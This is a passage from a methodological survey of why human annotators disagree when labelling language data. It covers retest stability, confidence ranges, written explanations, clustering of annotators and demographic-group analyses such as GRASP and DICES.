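| Overall | | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

Annotators changed about a quarter of their answers within two weeks. They differed from one another on about a third of the items, so much of the disagreement could have arisen without any lasting difference between people. Even the most consistent annotator repeated only 81.5% of their answers, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%. The items were chosen for being contentious, and annotators would probably repeat more of their answers on ordinary ones.

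Abercrombie and colleagues expected the social tasks to show more subjectivity, but the gap between stability and reliability was widest for entailment. They suggest that the offence and anaphora items were easier, since both kinds of agreement were higher there. Those are also the tasks with only two labels, which raises chance agreement. Chance agreement contributes equally to stability and reliability, so the gap between them is a better guide to differing views than either score alone.

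The cell for straightforward items held 40% of the items, the cell for ambiguity, difficulty or poor work held 36.5%, the cell for differing views held 14.5%, and the fourth cell, which should be nearly empty, held 9%. With 16 people per item, some of these placements must be due to chance.

To check the interpretations, two researchers read the items and labelled them "subjective", "ambiguous" or "straightforward". Their labels did not predict either kind of agreement (p = 0.26), and Abercrombie and colleagues say that the experiment failed to validate the matrix. However, the check was itself unreliable because the two researchers agreed too little on the labels, with a kappa that ranged from 0.47 for entailment to 0.02 for anaphora.

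Even a perfect measure of stability would not separate all the causes of disagreement. An annotator may see that "I'm just mad at my agent" has two readings and still choose the same one every time, which would make an ambiguous item look like a difference in views. Stable answers can also be wrong, as in Chew and colleagues' example of an annotator without medical knowledge who twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures.

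Memory can also make people's answers look more stable than they are. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how consistently people relabelled the same items. People often did the relabelling within a single session, when they could still remember their first answers. Two of the papers varied the interval, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and consistency fell in both as the interval grew. A longer interval reduces the effect of memory, but it also gives people time to change their minds.

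### Asking annotators how sure they are

Annotators can also report their uncertainty in the first round. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people mark a range of acceptable ratings on a scale instead of a single point. A wide range suggests that the annotator finds the item ambiguous, while ranges in different places suggest that annotators disagree.

On a scale from 0 to 1, let wᵢ be the width of annotator i's range and Oᵢⱼ the share of that range that overlaps annotator j's. With n annotators, the two scores are

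Ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ

Disagreement = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (Oᵢⱼ − wⱼ)

where j runs over everyone except i. Wide ranges overlap more often by luck, and Chen and Zhang subtract wⱼ because they take it as the overlap to expect if annotator j had placed the range at random. Three invented pairs of annotators show how the scores behave:

| First range | Second range | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
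| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If allowed only one rating each, both the top pair and the middle pair might have answered 0.25 and 0.75. The ranges show that the top pair are unsure, while the middle pair are sure but far apart. The ranges don't overlap in either the middle or the bottom pair, yet the bottom pair, whose ranges are wide, gets four times the disagreement score. The formula can therefore understate disagreement between people who are certain of their answers. It also ignores the distance between ranges that do not overlap.

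Chen and Zhang used the scores to choose a remedy for each item. They added context to ambiguous items. For disputed items, small groups of crowdworkers discussed why their ranges differed and wrote a guideline for future annotators, such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic."

The test covered 50 word pairs that people rated for similarity and 50 Wikipedia comments that they rated for toxicity. The context was an example sentence for each word, or the comment to which the rated comment replied. New annotators rated every item under each condition, five to an item. For the tenth of items with the highest scores at the start, the results were:

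| Change | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ambiguity after adding context | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Fall in disagreement after adding guidelines | 22.2% | 11.2% |

A tenth of 50 items is only five. Items picked for extreme scores also tend to score less extremely the next time, whatever anyone does to them. The other remedy did not significantly reduce the score on the same items, which is somewhat reassuring.

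Both remedies had side effects. Adding context to every item raised average disagreement by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments, although neither increase was significant by the study's threshold. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines significantly increased ambiguity, perhaps because they made people think of new relationships between the words. In a simulation that applied the matching remedy only to the highest-scoring items, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly.

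Disagreement can fall after a new guideline even if nobody had misunderstood the task. An annotator who finds an insult aimed at a policy toxic can follow a rule that says otherwise without changing their mind. The ranges annotators give have a similar limit, because a narrow range shows only that the annotator is confident, and a confident annotator can still be wrong.

### Asking for reasons

Researchers sometimes try to work out afterwards why annotators disagreed. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (2023), Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues had a linguist identify why five annotators had disagreed about whether each of 2,574 tweets was offensive. The linguist's main explanation was subjectivity for 66% of the tweets, ambiguity for 20%, missing information for 14% and careless work for less than 1%. The last figure is low partly because the dataset's creators had already screened out poor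 annotators.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. A second linguist labelled 200 of the tweets and agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.59, and about 40% of the tweets received more than one cause. The linguists also knew nothing about the annotators. They inferred "personal bias" largely from the tweet's topic, assuming that people's politics affect how they judge tweets about elections or protests.

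In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used the annotators' own judgements to identify errors. Four people labelled 500 NLI items, with several labels allowed per item, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, shown without names and including their own, made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

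In one item, a text states that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and annotators had to say whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two chose "neutral" because the text gives no maximum price. One chose "contradiction" because the text mentions cents and not $5, and one chose "entailment". The annotators who chose "contradiction" and "entailment" later rejected their own explanations, which left only "neutral". But two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation for "contradiction", so a majority vote among them would have kept that label.

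| Labels kept | Labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those their own authors still accepted | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those most colleagues accepted | 1.28 | 0.69 |

When each label is counted once per item, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. Many items still kept more than one label, so the original disagreement included both mistakes and views that people stood by. The items came from a collection of contested items, so the error rate may be lower elsewhere. Part of the rise in alpha is also due to the deletions.

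Rare labels were more likely to be mistakes, but most were not, so vote counts alone would have been a poor way to find the mistakes. An earlier project had collected labels from 100 crowdworkers for each of these items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked their own annotators' labels by how few of those crowdworkers had chosen them, and 35 of the top 100 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random selection.

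This method does not let the majority overrule anyone, but a withdrawn label is not conclusive evidence of a mistake. Annotators judged their old answers alongside everyone else's explanations, and some may have given in to a persuasive argument or to the majority view. Others may have made a mistake and approved it again on review.

Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of receiving a label that departed from the consensus. This is partly a result of their method, because they used the annotations to identify ambiguous items. More surprisingly, the odds that annotators would later reject their own labels were about a third lower on ambiguous items.

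They also modelled who approved whose explanations, and concluded that the data fit personal interpretations better than a single shared truth. This is less clear from the variances, which were 0.94 between items, 1.16 between judges and 0.23 between particular pairings of author and judge. The variance between judges shows that some people approved explanations more readily than others, which may be only a difference in strictness. The variance between pairings is better evidence of shared interpretations, but it is much smaller, and the pairings include annotators judging their own work. Four annotators are also too few to estimate such variances precisely.

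Explanations can also show that people chose the same label for different reasons. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares annotation with qualitative analysis, in which researchers read texts closely and develop their own categories as they go. In a hypothetical example, three people choose the more harmful of two chatbot answers about stealing credit card details. A social worker and a lawyer choose the same answer, one because it describes irresponsible behaviour in detail and the other because it gives out illegal information. A journalist chooses the other answer because it contains no warning.

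After reviewing 101 annotation papers, Wan and colleagues recommend that teams ask for such reasons and pay annotators for the extra effort. They also advise teams to try the task themselves first, ask about annotators' values and experiences, and let annotators add labels. The paper illustrates these proposals but does not test them. If the labels change during a project, answers from before and after the change may no longer be comparable.

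### Splitting a judgement into criteria

Written explanations take time to read and compare. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) instead breaks a judgement into yes-or-no questions. The task was to sort sentences from commercial documents by the kind of benefit they offer a buyer: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, or obligation and safety. Domain experts wrote three questions for each category, such as whether a sentence mentions a financial gain or a mandatory requirement.

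If annotators split almost evenly on a question, its wording may be unclear. If they instead answer yes to questions from several categories, they may agree about what the sentence contains and differ only because they must pick one category. For example, one sentence in the study advertises software that automates data processing and frees a team for strategic analysis. A reader could file it under efficiency, job satisfaction or, since automation reduces human error, safety.

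Five AI language models answered the nine questions for 4,699 sentences. Among sentences where at least one model said yes, the vote split three to two, in either direction, in 38.2% of cases for "mandatory requirement" and 23.3% for "perceived quality". Rair and colleagues point out that "mandatory" could mean required by law, by contract or in practice. They counted a sentence as fitting a category if even one model said yes. By this generous standard, 1,951 sentences fitted at least one category, and 44.6% of those fitted more than one.

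Five human experts also sorted a sample of the sentences, choosing one category for each. They split most often between performance and user experience, on 37.5% of the relevant sentences, compared with about 15% and 17% for the other two pairs of categories. The models' answers also overlapped most often on performance and user experience. This supports the diagnosis at the level of categories, but it does not show that people would find the same individual questions unclear, because the experts never answered them.

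Like any result from a single round of votes, a near-tie cannot show whether annotators were generally unsure about a question or split into two groups that interpreted it differently. Rair and colleagues note that a team could respond by tightening the wording, adding a rule for breaking ties or allowing several categories, depending on what the labels are for.

### One peak or several

When annotators answer on a numerical scale, the distribution of their ratings can provide evidence about why they disagree. The ratings should form a single bell curve if everyone perceives the same thing and makes small random errors, and two clusters if there are two interpretations.

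Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on NLI. They took nearly 500 items from five existing datasets and had 50 crowdworkers rate how strongly one text implied the other. They then compared two descriptions of the ratings. One was a single bell curve, and the other was a mixture, which adds several curves together:

f(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, σₖ²)

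Each curve N has its own centre μₖ and spread σₖ, and πₖ is the share of ratings that belong to it. According to *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), the mixture described the ratings better. The disagreements also persisted when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected more ratings or varied the amount of context. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) adds that the five datasets had reported high agreement, which concealed the disputed items.

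This is good evidence against small random errors around one answer, but weaker evidence of two camps. A mixture can fit better just because the ratings are lopsided or pile up at the end of the scale. Two equally common curves with the same spread produce separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Even two clear peaks would not show whether each person belongs firmly to one of them. A team would need repeated answers from the same people to find out. A split that persists as the sample grows could still be error, since a mistake that 30% of people make will still account for about 30% of the answers.

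*The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* examines sentences that leave an action unstated, as when "began the book" means "began reading the book". Annotators disagreed about what such sentences implied, but the study reports that only one label was typically correct and attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario.

### Difficult questions with a stated standard

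People can also disagree about how well an answer meets a standard that nobody disputes. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (Kellert, Kondury and colleagues, 2026) examines 6,323 answers that 299 people in Ecuador and Peru gave to questions about COVID-19. Four students scored the answers from 0 to 1 according to how closely they matched guidance from the World Health Organization and national health ministries. Agreement varied by question, with a weighted Fleiss' kappa between 0.42 and 0.70 on the seven main questions.

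Kellert and colleagues found that differences between questions accounted for 33.7% of the variance in scores and differences between annotators for only 1.1%. They conclude that disagreement comes mainly from the difficulty of the questions. But their analysis divides up the variance in scores, not the disagreement between annotators. Even if the annotators had agreed on the score for every answer, questions could still have accounted for a third of the variance, because the public knew more about some topics than others. The 1.1% means only that no annotator was much stricter than the rest overall. The remaining 65.1% mixes differences between the respondents' answers with differences between annotators scoring the same answer.

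The study also shows why disagreement matters to people who use the scores. Urban respondents scored higher than rural ones on questions where annotators agreed well, but lower on questions with moderate agreement. There was no significant difference on questions with low agreement. The questions differed between agreement levels, so the reversal may reflect what people in each place knew about those topics, but a single average over all the questions would have hidden it.

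### Held views and justified views

Repeated answers, confidence ranges and explanations can show that an annotator really holds a view, but not that the view is reasonable. Chew and colleagues warn that two annotators may consistently agree because they share a bad shortcut, such as assuming that texts with many words in common must imply each other. Two stable groups of annotators may also turn out to be specialists and novices. Clustering would find the groups in either case, but would not show whether both were right.

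Calling a label valid therefore requires a standard, which a team should write down before looking at the answers. The health study used official guidance as its standard, although Kellert and colleagues acknowledge that this guidance may leave out legitimate local knowledge. For toxicity, the standard depends on what annotators are asked. If they must say whether a comment offends them personally, they can be wrong only by misreporting their own reaction. If they must say whether it would drive other people out of a discussion, they can answer sincerely and consistently but still misjudge how those people would react.

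Suppose a comment urges readers to drive out an ethnic minority, and an annotator labels it harmless because they share that aim. The annotator gives the same answer a month later, marks a narrow range, explains the choice clearly and has the agreement of others on the panel. A dataset that records how a population reacts to comments should include that answer, but one that records which comments break a website's rule against incitement should treat it as an error, because the rule applies whether or not the reader approves of the comment.

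## Finding groups of annotators who interpret alike

Suppose six annotators, A to F, label the comments in two datasets as toxic or harmless. Each dataset has 20 comments, and every comment splits the annotators three to three. In the first dataset, each of the 20 possible trios agrees that exactly one comment is toxic. In the second, A, B and C label the same ten comments toxic, and D, E and F label the other ten toxic. This might happen if each trio excused insults aimed at the other's politicians.

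Krippendorff's alpha is the same for both datasets. On each comment, nine of the 15 pairs of annotators disagree, so Dₒ = 9/15 = 0.6. The pool holds 60 labels of each kind, so

Dₑ = (2 × 60 × 60) / (120 × 119) = 0.504

and α = 1 − 0.6/0.504 = −0.19.

The CrowdTruth 2.0 scores are also the same. Six of the 15 pairs of annotators agree on each comment, which gives a unit quality score (UQS) of 0.4. Each annotator agrees with two of the five others on every comment, so worker-worker agreement is 0.4. The others cast two votes for the annotator's label and three against it, so worker-unit agreement is 2/√13 = 0.55. Every annotator's worker quality score (WQS) is therefore 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22, and since all the weights are equal, further rounds don't change the scores.

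| Measure | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| UQS of every comment | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| WQS of every annotator | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Annotation quality score of both labels | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Unit-annotation score of both labels | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agreement between two annotators | 0.4 for every pair | 1 within a trio, 0 across trios |

Only the last row differs. In the first dataset, any two people are both in the "toxic" trio on four comments and both outside it on another four, so they agree on 8 of 20.

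Alpha, entropy and vote share can't distinguish the two datasets because they depend only on how many votes each label gets on each comment. If two annotators swapped their answers to one comment, the counts would stay the same, and enough swaps would turn the first dataset into the second. CrowdTruth keeps track of individuals, but it averages each person's agreement with everybody else. In the first dataset, annotator A agrees with each of the other five people 40% of the time. In the second, A always agrees with two of them and never with the other three, so the average is 0.4 in both.

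*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) makes the same point about ratings of political images. Two images can have identical response distributions even if Democrats and Republicans lean opposite ways on one, and young and old people do so on the other.

A pairwise agreement matrix, which lists how often each pair of annotators agrees, keeps this information. It would also show the two annotators in the earlier panel of ten who agreed with each other but not with the rest, and whose label CrowdTruth's weighting almost eliminated.

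### From a matrix to groups

The trios are easy to see with six annotators, but with hundreds, researchers use clustering software, which sorts people into groups by their answers alone.

The software first needs a distance for each pair of annotators, usually 1 minus their agreement. If one label is much more common than the others, Cohen's kappa is a better basis than raw agreement because it corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa is −0.2 for every pair in the first dataset, while in the second it is 1 for pairs within a trio and −1 for pairs across trios.

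Pairs with few items in common are a problem. Two people who agree on both of the two comments they share look closer than two who agree on 90 out of 100, although the evidence for the second pair is much better. A team can leave such pairs blank, or pull their agreement towards the average for all pairs:

adjusted agreement = (m + k × a) / (s + k)

Here s is the number of shared items, m is the number of matches, a is the average agreement, and k sets how strong the pull towards a is. With a = 0.6 and k = 10, two matches out of two give 0.67, and 90 out of 100 give 0.87.

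The next decision is how many groups to form. Hierarchical clustering starts with every annotator alone and repeatedly merges the closest groups. In the second dataset it joins each trio at a distance of 0 and can join the two trios only at a distance of 1, a jump that suggests stopping at two groups. In the first dataset every distance is 0.6, so there is no natural place to stop. A common guide is the silhouette score, calculated for each annotator as

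(b − w) / max(b, w)

where w is the average distance to the rest of the annotator's own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. It is 1 for everyone in the second dataset, and 0 for everyone in the first if the software divides them into two trios.

Clustering software returns groups even when the answers contain none, so the result needs a test. One method shuffles the answers to each comment among the people who labelled it and repeats the analysis many times. Shuffling keeps the vote totals for each comment but removes any consistent tendency for particular people to agree. If six annotators split three to three on each of 20 comments, a typical shuffle still produces about one pair who agree on 12 or more, so one such pair is weak evidence of a group. A shuffle would divide the annotators into the same two trios on all 20 comments only once in ten billion billion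 times.

A dataset can pass this test without containing different interpretations. Suppose everyone ranks the comments from mildest to worst in the same order, but half the annotators are more willing to label a comment "toxic". The strict annotators will agree more with one another than with the lenient ones, so the software will separate them. A more constrained shuffle controls for this by also preserving how often each person used each label. It finds two annotators who gave opposite answers to one comment and the reverse answers to another, then swaps their answers on both comments. If the groups still stand out against the shuffled data, they differ over which comments are toxic as well as how many.

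It also helps to form the groups using half the items, then check on the other half that members still agree more with each other than with outsiders.

### Groups found from answers alone

*Anveshan* (Bhardwaj, Passonneau and colleagues, 2010) is an early study of this kind. Five or six trained annotators chose the dictionary sense for 100 uses of each of ten common words. The researchers wanted to separate three causes of low agreement: one unusual annotator, senses that people confuse, and subgroups with systematically different readings.

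For the word "long", one annotator overused "none of the above", and removing that person raised agreement (alpha) from 0.67 to 0.80. For "say", one annotator preferred the sense "expressing words" and another preferred "report or maintain", which suggested that the two senses were hard to tell apart. For "show", two pairs of annotators seemed to interpret the word alike. Their alphas were 0.52 and 0.53, compared with about 0.46 for all five annotators.

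The gap is small for 100 items, and the study relied heavily on how often each person used each sense. It compared these frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two people use each sense as often as each other. But in the second dataset above, all six annotators call half the comments toxic, so the divergence between any two is 0 even when they never agree.

*Parting Crowds* (Kairam and Heer, 2016) gave the approach its best-known name, crowd parting. Crowdworkers had marked entities, such as names, in Wikipedia articles and tweets, and the researchers used automated clustering to group the workers by their patterns of response. On a plot of the results, no single group surrounded the expert labels in either dataset. Each group differed from the experts in its own systematic way, which averaging all the workers would have hidden. Kairam and Heer described the groups'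 interpretations as divergent but valid.

Nguyen, Lease and Wallace also clustered crowdworkers who had marked named entities, but treated the patterns as types of error. Their model estimated the correct labels and the groups together, which produced better groups than estimating the labels first. The two studies used similar analyses but described their findings in opposite ways, and clustering alone is not enough to determine which description is right.

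*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test, with 40 datasets for sentiment analysis, emotion classification and hate speech detection in 18 languages, most of them African. It measures agreement between each pair of annotators with Cohen's kappa, or by the overlap between their sets of labels if they could choose several, and groups the annotators with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. For example, it divided the 11 people who labelled tweets in Nigerian Pidgin into groups of three, three and five.

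The method sets the number of groups from the number of labels per item, not from the pattern of agreement. If every item has at least three labels, it forms three groups, partly because an odd number prevents ties when the groups later vote. If the same people labelled every item, each person becomes a group of one, so the method would miss the two trios in the opening example. Because of this rule, the researchers clustered annotators in only 15 of the 40 datasets.

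For those 15 datasets, Belay and colleagues trained AI models on each group's labels and compared them with models trained on individual annotators' labels. They combined the models in three ways, and with each one the group models had a higher F1 than the individual models in 11 of the 15 datasets. One of these combinations, a simple vote among separately trained models, also beat a model trained on majority labels in 11 datasets.

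These results are weak evidence about whether the groups held different views. The test used majority votes as the correct answers, so a group got no credit for reading tweets differently from the majority. Grouping also gives each model more data. One Pidgin annotator had labelled 46.3% of the tweets and another only 3.9%, too few to train a good model. Random groups would also have provided more data, but the study did not try them or shuffle the labels.

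Two of the majority-vote models apparently failed to learn. Their F1 scores, averaged over the three sentiment labels, were 23.5 for Nigerian Pidgin and 26.5 for Mozambican Portuguese. A model that gave every tweet the most common label would score about the same, so the large improvements on these two datasets are not a fair measure of the method.

### Comparing groups known in advance

If a team has recorded its annotators' age, gender or nationality, it can test whether people in these groups answer alike. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, set out a framework for doing this. It calculates agreement within a group, usually with Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement between that group and everyone else. The second figure works like alpha but compares only annotators on opposite sides of the divide. The group association index is the ratio of the two:

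GAI = agreement within the group / agreement with everyone else

An index above 1 means members agree with one another more than with outsiders. An index below 1 means the reverse, which can happen when a category combines people with different views.

The ratio is misleading when groups strongly oppose each other. If A, B and C in the second dataset were women and the others were men, agreement among the women would be 1 and agreement between women and men would be −1. The ratio would then be −1, which wrongly suggests that the women have no shared view. The ratio also becomes very large when cross-group agreement is close to 0, so it is better to read it alongside the two agreement figures used to calculate it.

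Prabhakaran and colleagues test significance by shuffling the annotators' demographic profiles while leaving all their labels in place. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a more extreme result than the real groups. Ordinary tests would treat each label as separate evidence, but this method accounts for the same person supplying many of them. It also shows why the number of annotators matters more than the number of items. Six annotators can be divided into three women and three men in only 20 ways, and two of these produce the same pair of trios as the real groups. Counting ties, p therefore cannot fall below 2/20 = 0.1, even if the two trios disagree on a million comments.

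The framework computes a one-sided p-value, using whichever side the result fell on. A group with no real association with the answers would therefore get a p-value below 0.05 about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

### Conversational safety in DICES

One of the two datasets in the GRASP study comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). It contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each of 123 annotators in the United States judged every conversation on 16 safety questions. An annotator's overall label was "unsafe" if they answered "unsafe" to any question. Two annotators could therefore give the same overall label even if one was worried about misinformation and the other about bias.

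The researchers removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The dataset's totals before and after show that they removed 14 of the 61 men but 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine annotators (a gender-neutral term for Latino and Latina). The removals may have been justified, but they could affect comparisons between the groups.

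Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant results for age or gender alone. Among racial groups and combinations of race and gender, these had an index significantly different from 1 before correction for multiple tests:

| Group | Annotators | Agreement within group | Agreement with everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
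| All Latine annotators | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The analysis produced 60 results, three for each of 20 groups. Seventeen reached p < 0.05, whereas about six would have done so under this test if demographics had nothing to do with the answers. Prabhakaran and colleagues then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant. Only two results remained significant after the correction, the index for White men and the agreement of Latine women with everyone else.

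Latine women agreed with other people more than expected, so their result is not evidence of a separate perspective. White men do look like a group that interprets conversations alike. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute this to the men's preference for "safe", which they chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe". But alpha already allows for a preference that a whole group shares, so the nine men must also have agreed to some extent about which conversations were unsafe.

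Which group agrees most also depends on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues report that Latine annotators had the highest agreement by alpha, but White annotators had the highest by entropy and by the share of votes for the most popular answer. The last two measures do not correct for chance, so they favour a group that uses one label most of the time.

To decide which characteristics matter most when recruiting annotators, Prabhakaran and colleagues compare the highest index in each category. This favours categories with many small groups, because the highest of ten noisy figures will usually exceed the highest of two or three. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the combination of race and gender matters more than age.

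The second dataset in the GRASP study, D3, provides stronger evidence of group differences. In it, 4,309 people in eight world regions rated 4,554 social media posts for offensiveness. The index was 1.31 for North America, 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.22 for Western Europe, and all three remained significant after the correction. Clustering individuals would be difficult here, since each person rated only about 35 posts and fewer than 1% of pairs of people had rated a post in common. Comparing known groups still works because it pools all the pairs who had.

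Agreement within these groups was still low. Alpha was 0.143 among North Americans and 0.110 between them and everyone else, so most of the disagreement in the dataset would remain if all the annotators came from one region.

### The polarisation index

The group association index describes a whole dataset. To find the individual items that divide known groups, researchers can use the polarisation index, which Sohail Akhtar, Valerio Basile and Viviana Patti developed for hate speech. It is high when each group agrees internally but the annotators as a whole do not:

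P = (average agreement within groups) × (1 − agreement among all annotators)

With two labels, agreement in a set of n answers is ((n₁ − n₂)/n)², where n₁ and n₂ are the number of votes for each label. Agreement ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote.

If one group is A, B and C and the other is D, E and F, every comment in the second dataset has P = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. In the first dataset, two comments split the annotators into these same groups and also have P = 1. On the other 18, each group splits two to one, so its agreement is (1/3)² = 0.11 and P is also 0.11. The average P over all 20 comments is 0.2.

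The index depends heavily on the size of the groups. A group of one always agrees with itself, so if a team put each of the six annotators in a separate group, every comment in both datasets would score 1. Small groups also inflate the index, as does choosing the groups after looking at the answers. Shuffling annotators between groups while keeping the group sizes fixed shows how high the index would be by chance.

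### Multilevel models for overlapping groups

The effect of belonging to one group can depend on which other groups a person belongs to, which researchers call intersectionality. Even if South Asian women answer differently from everyone else, the averages for women and for South Asian people may both be unremarkable.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, looked for such combinations using multilevel models. These estimate the effects of individuals, items and groups together. In simplified form, the tendency of annotator i to call conversation j unsafe is

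yᵢⱼ = α + rᵢ + cⱼ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₁X₂ + ε

The term rᵢ accounts for how strict each annotator is, and cⱼ for how alarming each conversation is. X₁ is 1 if the annotator is, for example, South Asian, and X₂ is 1 if the annotator is a woman; otherwise each is 0. The coefficient β₃ is the extra effect of being both. The last term, ε, is the variation the other terms don't explain. The model then uses cut-off points to turn y into "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe".

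Without rᵢ, the model would treat repeated answers from one person as independent evidence about a group. If nine White men each rate 350 conversations, they supply 3,150 answers, but those answers come from only nine people, and one very lenient person could make the whole group look lenient.

The study combined three rounds of data collection, covering 1,340 conversations (including the 350 above) and 252 annotators in the United States and India. Race and gender had clear effects only in combination. South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to report a conversation as unsafe, while East Asian women were less likely, with estimated odds 53.5% lower than those for White men. If the "Asian" category in the GRASP analysis mixed people from both backgrounds, that might help explain why Asian women agreed so little with one another.

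Including the combinations hardly improved the model's predictions, as Homan and colleagues acknowledge. Its general predictors accounted for 29.7% of the variation, up from 28.1%. Not all of that share is due to demographics, because the predictors included the round of data collection, which made the largest difference. The third round used more unsafe conversations by design.

The findings on age are unclear. One passage says that older annotators gave fewer "safe" ratings, but a figure caption and the discussion say that younger annotators were more likely to answer "unsafe".

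Estimates for small subgroups are especially uncertain. The study included ten Indigenous annotators, and it estimated that those with no more than a high school education had 3.12 times the odds of answering "unsafe" that White annotators had. According to the model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.79 and 15.71 (the 95% credible interval), so the data are compatible with odds slightly lower than those of White annotators or nearly 16 times as high.

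The way the researchers selected annotators could also have hidden some differences. They excluded 31 people as unreliable after checking each case by hand, and one of the warning signs was an unusually high rate of disagreement with others.

### Group differences and individual answers

Several other studies have found systematic differences between groups. Homan and colleagues describe one with 17,280 annotators, in which LGBTQ+ people were more likely than others to call social media posts toxic. Aroyo and colleagues cite another that found significant differences between the toxicity ratings of African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators and people who belonged to neither group. The characteristics that matter vary by task. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a study of sentiment in which ratings differed systematically between racial groups but not between men and women.

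A real difference between groups can still be a poor guide to what any one member thinks, and assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. Homan and colleagues give the example of a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds cheerfully. About 70% of the 23 Black annotators called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. Someone who guessed "unsafe" for every Black annotator and "not unsafe" for every White annotator would be right about 32 of the 48 people, while guessing "unsafe" for everyone would be right about 25. Knowing race improves the guess, but it is still wrong for a third of the people, even in a conversation the researchers chose to illustrate a large difference.

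Differences in agreement are smaller still. Suppose a fraction p of one group and q of another would call a comment toxic. On average, two people from the same group agree more often than two people from different groups by

(p − q)²

If 60% of one group and 40% of the other say "toxic", two people agree 52% of the time within a group and 48% across groups, a difference of only 4 percentage points. A large study could detect the 20-point gap in "toxic" labels between the groups with great confidence, even though knowing a person's group helps little in predicting their label.

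In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much demographics help to predict individual annotators' toxicity labels. They took AI models trained to predict each annotator's labels and added components for the annotators' demographic groups. This did not significantly improve the predictions, and they concluded that individual behaviour depends on much more than demographics. The groups may still have differed, because the models had already learned about each person from that person's own labels, which may have left little for demographics to add.

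A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (2025), trained large language models on five tasks with annotators' demographic details. Predictions improved, but mainly because the models learned to identify individual annotators from their combinations of characteristics. The models learned little about how those characteristics related to the answers.

Politics may be an exception when the items are political. Sirotkina collected about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images from 5,575 adults in the United States. To check whether differences between groups were stable, Sirotkina randomly split each group in half and calculated the gap between groups separately in each half. Across images, the two sets of gaps correlated at 0.74 for political party, 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender. An image that divided one set of Democrats and Republicans usually divided the other set too, but this was much less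 true of men and women.

Sirotkina describes the gender and age gaps as about 80% noise, which is somewhat too pessimistic because the correlations are for gaps calculated from only half the people. The standard correction for this, 2r/(1 + r), gives a reliability of about 0.33 for gender, 0.43 for age and 0.85 for party. The age gaps would also have been noisier than the party gaps even if age mattered just as much, because a typical image had about 30 ratings from each party but perhaps only seven to ten from each age group.

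Studying combinations of characteristics requires far more data than studying one characteristic at a time. Sirotkina cites a rule of thumb that detecting an interaction between two characteristics takes about 16 times as many people as detecting the effect of one. The rule assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect, which quadruples the sample needed. Comparing four subgroups instead of two quadruples it again. The DICES analysis had 104 annotators in ten combinations of race and gender, with 4 to 16 people in each, so it could reliably detect only very large differences.

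Averaging over many items can also hide real differences. In Sirotkina's data, women gave higher ratings than men to 76% of the images about guns, and men gave higher ratings than women to 78% of the images about LGBTQ+ issues. Pooling both topics could show almost no gender gap, although men and women differed in a consistent direction on each.

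## How the way labels are collected shapes disagreement

A team can raise or lower the disagreement in its dataset by rewriting the instructions, even if the items and annotators stay the same. The number of annotators, the payment rules and the available labels also affect disagreement, so anyone comparing two datasets needs to know how each team collected its labels.

### Descriptive and prescriptive instructions

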